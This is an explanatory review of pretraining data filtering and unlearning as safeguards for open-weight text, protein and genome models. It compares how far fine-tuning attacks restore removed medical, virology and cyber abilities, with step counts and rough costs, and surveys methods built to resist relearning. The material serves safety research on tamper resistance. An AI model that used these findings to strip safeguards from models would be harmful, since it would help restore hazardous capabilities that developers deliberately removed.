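Filters such as those used by Anthropic and by O'Brien and colleagues drop whole documents, while a token filter hides only the unwanted words within a document.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, tested filtering individual tokens from the training data. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while keeping knowledge of the neighbouring subject of biology.

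To find examples of medical tokens, Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it strongly. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens with a weaker response, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier on the labelled text and ran it on the whole training collection.

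They tested two ways of filtering the medical tokens they identified. Loss masking keeps the tokens in the model's context but leaves them out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal does the same masking and also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

In models of 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the share of text filtered between 3% and 50%. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering did less harm on biology text than document filtering did. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but not their scores in other subjects. The token-filtered models also wrote answers to common health questions, one of which described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Claude Sonnet 4 graded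 these answers as about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, though a caption in the paper gives the figure as up to 20 times.

### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford also measured how far filtering sets a model back:

slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss)

The slowdown for the 1.8-billion-parameter models was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal, and it was less in smaller models. Medical loss falls steadily as developers use more computation, but more slowly in filtered models, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens.

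The figure of 7,000 needs some caution because it seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the data. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. Their largest model would have used about 870 times as much computation as their smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with an eighth of the computation of the smallest one they trained. The figure of 30 doesn't have this problem. Neither figure measures how much an attacker would have to spend, since an attacker starts from the finished model.

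Rathi and Radford directly compared filtering with RMU. They applied RMU to models trained on unfiltered text, then fine-tuned these and the filtered models on medical papers until each had the same medical loss as a model trained on unfiltered text without RMU. This fine-tuning requires access to the weights. The table shows how much text the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed to reach that loss, relative to RMU.

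| Defence | Fine-tuning text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

All three kinds of filtering withstood more fine-tuning than RMU, but document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, had a much smaller lead over RMU than the more than tenfold lead they found over circuit breaking. Part of the difference is probably due to how Rathi and Radford measured it. They counted the text needed to catch up completely, but the RMU model's loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, so it may have regained most of its ability long before then. The subject may also matter. Medical passages appear in many documents that are mainly about something else, and if a document filter leaves them in, the model starts fine-tuning with some medical knowledge.

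The comparison also covers only one unlearning method. NPO resisted fine-tuning better than RMU in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, so it might have come closer to document filtering or beaten it.

As the models grew, catching up took a smaller share of the original training computation for every defence, including filtering. The share shrank fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU increased with model size. It is uncertain how long either trend continues, because the largest of these models is about a sixty-fifth of the size of gpt-oss, which has roughly 120 billion parameters.

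### Refusal training on filtered models

A filtered model may still answer questions on the missing subject, but badly. A developer would usually want it to refuse instead, and earlier work on toxic language had suggested that filtering makes refusal harder to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

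The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model learned the task poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn when a model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This doesn't apply to toxic language, which consists mostly of ordinary words that the model has seen in other contexts. Their explanation fits their finding that filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both topics could teach a model to refuse them together, but would find it harder to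 set a different rule for each.

Of these studies, Rathi and Radford's comes closest to comparing refusal training, unlearning and filtering. It includes all three, but they added refusals to filtered models instead of testing them as an alternative, and did not try to remove the refusals. The table shows what each study tested.

| Study | Refusal training | Unlearning or circuit breaking | Data filtering |
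|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Attacked | RMU and NPO, attacked | Not tested |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Not tested | Circuit breaking, attacked | Attacked |
| Chen and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Measured without attacks |
| Wallace and colleagues | Attacked | Not tested | Attacked, with no unfiltered copy |
| Rathi and Radford | Added to filtered models, not attacked | RMU, attacked | Attacked |

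None of these experiments compared all three methods on the same base model with the same tests. That comparison would need one filtered and one unfiltered model, both trained as chat assistants. Researchers would train one copy of the unfiltered model to refuse, apply unlearning to another, and then give all the models the same prompts and fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues already had suitable pretrained models, so the remaining steps would take far less compute than pretraining did.

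### What developers disclose

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as a safety measure. They cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have all released open-weight models. Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the filtering is. OpenAI's model card says that the company filtered the data for gpt-oss "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", but this description doesn't include how much text the filter removed or missed. Anthropic's study describes its classifiers in more detail, but doesn't name any released Claude model trained on the filtered data.

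Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. She said companies could certainly filter their data, but outsiders can't know whether they do.

Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's claims about gpt-oss. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with OpenAI to test the maliciously fine-tuned model, which did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a browser. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method of the fine-tuning tests but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. SecureBio's tests give some evidence of what an attacker could get from gpt-oss, but they can't show how much more the attacker would have got without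 the filters.

The most detailed public claim by late 2026 came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October, it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had removed cyber-related material from the training data but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

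If those scores are shares of tasks completed, the measures doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still succeeded about four times out of five and did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified the results.

Moonshot's measures also apply later in training than pretraining data filtering does. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company took the hacking material out of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and out of the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking before then was presumably still in the weights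 when this training began, which might explain why the drop was modest. Another possible reason is that finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot set out to preserve those. Moonshot's two scores are also for the model as the company trained it, before anyone who downloads the weights has fine-tuned it on the missing material.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the most recent leading models in preliminary cyber tests. They could test K3.1 Pro the same way, but to check Moonshot's claim about its filter they would also need the unfiltered version, which the company has described only as a test model.

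## Filtering undone by fine-tuning in protein and genome models

The strongest evidence against filtering comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Protein language models train on proteins written as strings of amino-acid letters, and genome models train on DNA sequences. Biologists use them to predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation, and developers typically release the weights. To make the models less useful for designing viruses, some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "de facto mitigation of choice". In three studies, testers fine-tuned models filtered this way on viral sequences, and each time the models gained at least some of the missing ability.

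### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Only one of the three studies compared filtered models with matching unfiltered ones. The UK's AI Security Institute published it in October 2026 as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues). The researchers trained ESM-2, a widely used protein model design, from scratch at five sizes on about 50 million sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from human-infecting viruses (0.11% of the sequences), a broader one removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the broadest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble them (4.8%).

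The first test measured how well each model predicted a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein, using the same −log p loss as for text. The second used each model to rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The third used simple classifiers on the models' attention values to predict which parts of a protein, far apart in the chain, touch when it folds.

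Filtering worked as intended on all three tests, and its effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. At every size, the filtered models' loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models'. Rathi and Radford had found the same widening gap for medical text.

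The effect of filtering varied widely across viral families, which the averages don't show. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss in the largest model trained without viral proteins. It was also the only family with a clear drop on the mutation test. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance more there. Filtering made almost no difference for some other families.

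Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filters had removed, which requires access to the model weights and the sequences. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation recovery took for models trained with the broadest filter, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations).

| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Ranking mutations |
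|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The highest range is 47 to 79 US dollars of rented computing, excluding the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are public. The figures for hidden amino acids also come from a group made up largely of viruses that infect bacteria. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovering performance on proteins from pathogens on biosecurity control lists took less than half as much computation. Fine-tuning slightly worsened that model's predictions for non-viral proteins, but the loss was tiny compared with the viral performance it restored.

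Even fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone raised the largest filtered model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33% of the gap. However, the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, which left a gap of 0.091. The filtered model had probably got better at the task in general without learning what it had missed about viruses.

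These results come from one training run for each combination of model size and filter, and from one model design that already does relatively poorly on viral proteins. The researchers stopped pretraining at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and expect that longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. They did not test unlearning, so the study is not evidence that unlearning would have lasted longer than filtering.

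### Two studies of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight genome model. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. Both 2025 studies used the 7-billion-parameter version. Neither had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they can show that fine-tuning improved performance, but not what share of the performance lost to filtering it restored.

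Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss), which is 4 for a model that guesses evenly among the four letters of DNA. Median perplexity on the 12 test genomes fell from 3.83 to 3.55, which is still close to guessing. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, which was not a statistically significant difference from 3.55. Perplexity on the 110 training genomes fell much further, to 2.16, but some of that drop may be memorization.

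They also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, while an existing specialist tool scored 0.8. The fine-tuned model had learned something that carried over to a new virus, but the specialist tool would have been the better choice for such predictions.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species of a viral genus, then tested it on the missing species. Within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one GPU, its perplexity on that species fell to its level on harmless DNA from its training data. Transfer between genera was much weaker. In one family, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity on the missing genus by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no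 significant difference. On a mutation-ranking test, fine-tuning for about 29 GPU-hours raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of an unfiltered ESM-2 model.

Wei and colleagues also found signs of this ability without any fine-tuning. They trained linear probes on the model's activations, using measurements for 5,600 mutations, and reached a correlation of 0.159. Another probe predicted the virulence of influenza strains with a correlation of up to 0.46. They conclude that the model probably acquired harmful knowledge in pretraining despite the filter.

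That conclusion is stronger than the mutation result supports. The probe on Evo 2 scored 53% higher than the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary text model not trained on DNA. That puts Llama's score at about 0.10, or about two thirds of Evo 2's. The rest could come from general patterns in genes that Evo 2 learned from permitted genomes. In that case, the filter would have worked as designed but not removed everything that helps to predict viral mutations. In a blog post on the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) add that correlations of around 0.2 are far too low for reliable misuse.

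### Why the text models held out longer

These results seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered text models still trailed the unfiltered one when the test ended after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless describe those 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and put the cost at under 100 dollars. That figure, which starts from about 50 dollars for a single run, is the cost of the test, and nobody knows what a full recovery would have cost.

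The two experiments conflict less when compared on the same scale. The largest protein model closed its gap on hidden amino acids somewhere between 3,000 and 5,000 steps, and the token counts below are based on that range.

| | Largest protein model | Filtered text models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.25–0.42% | 0.06% |
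| Computation (exaFLOPs) | 14–24 | 13 |
| Gap to unfiltered model | Closed | Still open |

Relative to their original training, the text models received less fine-tuning than the protein model needed to catch up. They might also have caught up with four to eight times as much fine-tuning, but the experiment stopped too early to tell. The comparison is only rough because a protein token and a text token don't carry the same amount of information.

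Model size probably matters too, but tests within each kind of model have had mixed results. Larger protein models took more compute to restore and needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. In Rathi and Radford's text models, the share of pretraining compute needed for restoration shrank as the models grew. Neither trend shows how much of the difference between a 3-billion-parameter protein model and a 6.9-billion-parameter text model comes from size.

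The researchers who tested the protein models also had better fine-tuning data. They used every viral protein the filter had removed, whereas the main test on text models used a collection of biology papers rather than the full set of about 35 million documents that the strong filter had removed. Recovery can't depend on having all the removed data, though, because the protein models trained with the broadest filter recovered after fine-tuning on less than a fifth of the sequences it had removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried only a sample of the removed documents, which worked less well than the papers, so nobody knows whether the full set would close the gap between text and protein models.

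Another possible reason is the task. A protein model improves by learning patterns that many related sequences share, which may be why training on some species of virus helped Evo 2 with a missing one. The answer to a question about a particular virology experiment may appear in only a few papers, and training on other papers would help less. The Evo 2 results support the claim about shared patterns, but the claim about text is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning a filtered text model on some of the missing facts and asking about others.

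How much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering also depends on how recovery is defined. In the protein experiments, the largest model needed about three times as much computation to recover at predicting hidden amino acids as on the mutation tests. Its average score on those tests could match the unfiltered model's while its scores on some individual tests were still lower. The Evo 2 studies used looser standards, such as improvement over the starting model or a score close to that of a different model. By these standards, a text model would have counted as partly recovered much earlier.

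### Restricting the data as well as the training

If fine-tuning requires the removed data, controlling access to that data should make filtering more durable. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. When they removed only some virus families from the training data of their 650-million-parameter models, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models had not compensated by generalizing from the others.

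More than 100 researchers proposed such controls in the journal *Science* in February 2026, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). They want governments to restrict a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data to legitimate researchers and leave most biological data open. These controls would do little about sequences that are already public, including those used in the experiments above. Evo 2 also transfers quickly between related species, so restricting data on one species might not be enough if data on its close relatives remain available.

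Fine-tuning a protein model to undo filtering also takes skill, but a person who lacks it might now manage with a coding agent. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them, and that language models can now help people remove safeguards from biological models.

### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone does not make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on the relevant data or supply it in a prompt. His paper had reported both weaknesses. He now thinks the paper presented filtering too favourably and that he should have put more emphasis on how filtering fails.

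O'Brien has changed his mind most about information supplied to a model. The paper had argued that a model with a search tool would add little for an attacker who could read the documents directly. He says this reflected the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, he was using AI agents to run his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to program. An agent can save its user work by acting on what it reads, so a filtered model with the right documents might be useful even to someone who understands them.

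This is a good criticism of the paper's argument, but it relies on an analogy with programming. The paper's tests with single abstracts can't show whether the same holds for a long biology project.

O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve. He wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model both from learning dangerous material and from reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. He considers this an unsolved scientific problem. He also worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution, though his only example in the discussion is Moonshot AI. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, is also unsure whether tamper-resistant safeguards are achievable. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she recommends adding barriers outside the model, such as screening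 orders for synthetic DNA and detecting misuse early.

### Could a model work out what it never learned?

Fine-tuning and supplied documents both restore the missing information. A reader of O'Brien's original post about the study suggested that a capable model might reconstruct it without either. Someone could ask for something with the same effect as a weapon without naming the weapon, and the model might derive the answer from ordinary physics and chemistry. The remaining text might also contain "shadows" of what the filter removed, scattered through accounts of experiments, news reports and fiction. On this view, only removing basic science or weakening the model's reasoning would prevent reconstruction, and either would ruin the model for other purposes.

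The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of inventive work, but expected this weakness to matter less as the models improved. Another reader argued more bluntly that a model so easily kept ignorant could not be very smart.

Defenders of filtering can reply that its effect grew with model size in both the protein models and Rathi and Radford's medical text models. If larger models could infer what had been filtered out, the effect should have shrunk. This is evidence, but only about fairly small models that predicted missing words or amino acids. None of them reasoned at length before answering, as newer reasoning models do.

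A second reply is that some facts, such as the result of a particular experiment, can't be derived from general principles. Filtering offers less protection where a plan needs only well-known science, or where a model can propose several answers and someone can test them.

In the discussion of the original post, O'Brien argued more modestly that several simple measures might together provide some safety even if none is complete. Reconstruction would then make filtering less valuable, but not worthless. How much less valuable depends on how well a strong reasoning model performs without the relevant documents. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss and o4-mini came closest to measuring this, but the two models differed in too many other ways for the result to be conclusive.

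## Unlearning and training methods designed to resist relearning

Nobody designed RMU or NPO to survive further training, so their failure is weak evidence about what unlearning could achieve. From 2024 on, researchers built methods to withstand relearning, and these are a fairer test of unlearning. Some resist relearning for much longer than RMU does, at least in short tests. But the methods that come closest to matching data filtering train a new network or plan the removal before pretraining, so it is doubtful that they count as unlearning.

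### Simulating the attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR (tampering attack resistance), which practises against fine-tuning attacks during training. The developer starts with a model that already has some safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. At each step, the method takes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it briefly as an attacker would, and checks how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. The quantity to minimise is

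L_TAR = λ₁ × average of L_attack(θ′) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ for the importance of each term. The average covers several different attacks. The retain term combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the activations on it, much like the one in RMU.

Calculating exactly how each weight affects the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run may not be feasible. As a shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues work out what change would make the attacked copy worse and apply it to the original weights.

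The results depended heavily on the choice of L_attack. When training maximized the attacker's loss, as in gradient ascent, the model learned to give the attacker a huge loss for the first few steps, after which the loss fell and stayed low. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Entropy has a maximum, reached when every token is equally likely, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no upper limit. With entropy, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every stage of its run.

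"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which were not used in its training. New attacks were added to the tests when they broke earlier versions of TAR. The paper reports that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and resisted tampering far better than 12 other safeguards with similar MMLU scores. The paper's threat model gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker.

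The comparison with other safeguards averages results across attacks, which can hide a serious weakness. If 25 attacks failed and one recovered everything, the average would still look excellent, but an attacker could use the one that worked. Outside tests of TAR were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues cite findings that it made models less fluent and that fine-tuning could still undo it, and Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that it only suppresses answers.

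### Flat regions and distant weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) doesn't simulate a particular attack. It looks for weights at which unlearning would survive any small change:

minimise over θ: the largest value of L(θ + d) for any change d with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

Here L is the unlearning loss and ρ sets the size of the weight changes to guard against. Ordinary unlearning minimizes the loss only at the current weights, while SAM trains for a loss that stays low when the weights change slightly in any direction. This protects only against changes up to about ρ. Enough fine-tuning can move the weights further than that, so SAM should do better against short attacks than long ones.

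Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found similar results in an outside test, reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They applied SAM to 100-million-parameter models, then fine-tuned them for up to 500 steps on the material the models had unlearned. The stronger attacks significantly weakened the protection from both SAM and representation noising, another method meant to resist fine-tuning.

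Siddiqui and colleagues, who had found that image classifiers recovered forgotten airplanes without seeing them again, also looked for a way to predict which models would do so. One good predictor was how far unlearning had moved the weights. They measured this by the L₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on the straight line between the original and the unlearned one:

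θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ_original + t × θ_unlearned

If the loss stays low as the weights change gradually from the original model's to the unlearned model's, no loss barrier separates the two, and fine-tuning can presumably undo the unlearning easily. Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design methods that push the weights further from the original model's, and they report better resistance to relearning than earlier methods achieved.

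These results come from small image classifiers, and it is uncertain how well they carry over to language models. Moving the weights far also makes it harder to preserve the model's other abilities. NPO preserves more general ability than gradient ascent partly because it moves the weights away from the original model slowly, which is the opposite of what Siddiqui and colleagues recommend.

### Minor components of the activations

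*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) bases its method on a theory of why relearning is so quick. It analyses the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text. Each token's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, but most of the variation between tokens lies along a few directions, called dominant components. The many other directions are called minor components.

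Existing unlearning methods mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this from a simplified model of training:

share recovered along component k ≈ 1 − e^(−c × σ_k² × T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has recovered 99% of the change along the dominant component, it has recovered only about 4.5% along the minor one.

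Minor component unlearning removes the dominant part of the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. If a token's activations were (10, 1) and the dominant direction were (1, 0), the loss would be calculated from only (0, 1), so it would create little pressure to change the first number.

By the same formula, an attack 100 times as long would also recover 99% along the minor component. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice because minor components encode details of particular examples, so text about other facts pushes them in inconsistent directions that cancel out. This argument is reasonable when the attacker has only related text, but it doesn't apply when the attacker has text containing the missing facts.

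They tested the method as Deeb and Roger did, by retraining the model on four fifths of the forgotten questions and measuring its score on the rest. The table gives some of the biology results as percentages. "MLP breaking" is related to circuit breaking but acts on the multilayer perceptrons. "Gradient filtering" is an earlier technique called CIR, which removes dominant components from each weight update.

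| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 (no unlearning) | Not tested |
| NPO | 51.9 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| NPO with SAM | 53.4 | 29.2 | 61.9 |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking, minor components | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP breaking, gradient filtering | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking, gradient filtering, SAM | 64.9 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
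| MLP breaking, gradient filtering, minor components | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The model in the last row is the best evidence so far that a finished model can lose knowledge from pretraining. Unlearning lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. On questions about the removed knowledge, it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing after relearning, and still only 28.0% when the testers used the original model to guide the retraining. The same attack brought a model unlearned with gradient ascent back up to 64.7%.

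Most of the credit belongs to gradient filtering, which cut the relearned score from 58.8% to 29.7%. Working on minor components lowered it by another 3.3 points, and by only 1.3 points without gradient filtering. On cybersecurity, adding SAM to the filtered version worked better than adding minor components, with relearned scores of 28.5% and 31.6%. Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent, which fits most of their results but not this one. (Their figures for MLP breaking with SAM are identical for cybersecurity and for historical dates, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

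The test was also small. Only about 29 of the 144 biology questions were left for the final score, so a single question can move it by more than three points. The scores are average probabilities rather than counts of right answers, which makes them less noisy but doesn't make the 29 questions more representative. The improvement from minor components also appeared in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, though it was tiny for biology on Gemma. All of these results come from the method's developers.

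### How hard were the tests?

Attacks on filtered models were much longer. The table compares the further training in these tests with that in the main test by O'Brien and colleagues. It also includes another method built to resist relearning, which Tian and Zhou describe in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*. Their method disturbs the attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between tokens) most involved in hazardous text.

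| Method | Amount of further training |
|---|---|
| TAR | Hundreds of steps |
| SAM, as tested by Lee and colleagues | Up to 500 steps |
| Minor component unlearning, biology | 100 passes over about 115 questions |
| Tian and Zhou's method | Up to 50 forget-set examples |
| Data filtering | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens |

The comparison is approximate because steps can differ in size, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. A model that resists relearning for 500 steps might fail at 600 or still resist at 10,000. Circuit breaking stopped working early in the long test, and the newer methods need the same test before anyone can claim they match filtering.

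The tests also measure different things. Minor component unlearning passed a test of whether forgotten facts return when a model learns other facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on papers that contained the answers, to see how fast an attacker could teach them the subject. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, for instance if unlearning had removed a few hundred facts but left the background knowledge that makes them easy to relearn.

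### Distillation after unlearning

If hidden knowledge remains in an unlearned model's weights, a developer could get rid of it by starting with new weights. Distillation trains a student network to match the probabilities that a teacher network gives to every possible next token at each point in a text. Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Its predictions don't show the unwanted knowledge, so the student shouldn't learn it from them.

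One experiment tested how a model's weights affect relearning. Researchers trained an ordinary model and a filtered one, which never saw the unwanted material. They then trained the ordinary model to copy the filtered model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, so the unlearning looked successful in behavioural tests. But when they fine-tuned the copy and the filtered model on the unwanted material, the copy relearned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and learned the filtered model's outputs relearned about as slowly as the filtered model.

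The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from the weights one of them inherited. Matching a filtered model's behaviour is therefore not enough. This is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, which mostly compare outputs.

The experiments used harmless skills as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In one, a model trained on about a billion tokens each of Korean and English had to forget Korean but keep English. In the other, a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues unlearned each skill with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every next token the same probability on forget-set text. They then distilled the unlearned models into freshly initialized networks of the same design.

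During 500 steps of fine-tuning, the students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the filtered model. How well a student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher scored 62% on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on the ones it should lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU student also resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student.

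A fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the old one only partway. They call this method UNDO. It mixes the unlearned weights with random noise before distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. In between, the noise damages the network, and distillation repairs the abilities the teacher still shows. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but required more repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute.

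That saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured compute by counting training steps, which leaves out the extra computation for the teacher's predictions during distillation. If the teacher is the same size as the student, its predictions add about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the operations. The clearer advantage is that the developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data to unlearn the topic, whereas a filter has to sort all of it.

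The comparison with filtering used models of 100 million parameters and skills that are easy to separate. It is easy to tell whether a document is in Korean, but harder to tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, a publicly available pretrained model. They shrank its weights by a quarter, without adding noise, and distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of its pretraining data. This made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant across seven kinds of relearning attack. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of distillation, which is plausible but hasn't been tested with a full-length distillation run.

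### Gradient routing and removable modules

Another approach is to control where a model stores knowledge as it learns. Normally, each training text updates every weight in the network. *Gradient Routing*, a 2024 proposal, blocks some of these updates so that text about a chosen subject changes only the parts of the network the developer has selected.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into a pretraining method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The work is a collaboration between AE Studio, a company that builds software and researches AI safety, and Anthropic. They add a small module for each sensitive subject beside the multilayer perceptron in every layer, so that the output for an input x becomes

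output = E_core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

E_core is the main perceptron, E₁ and E₂ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the virology module is on and always learns, while the core learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, the core always learns, and a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core works well with or without the modules. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or keep it for approved users only.

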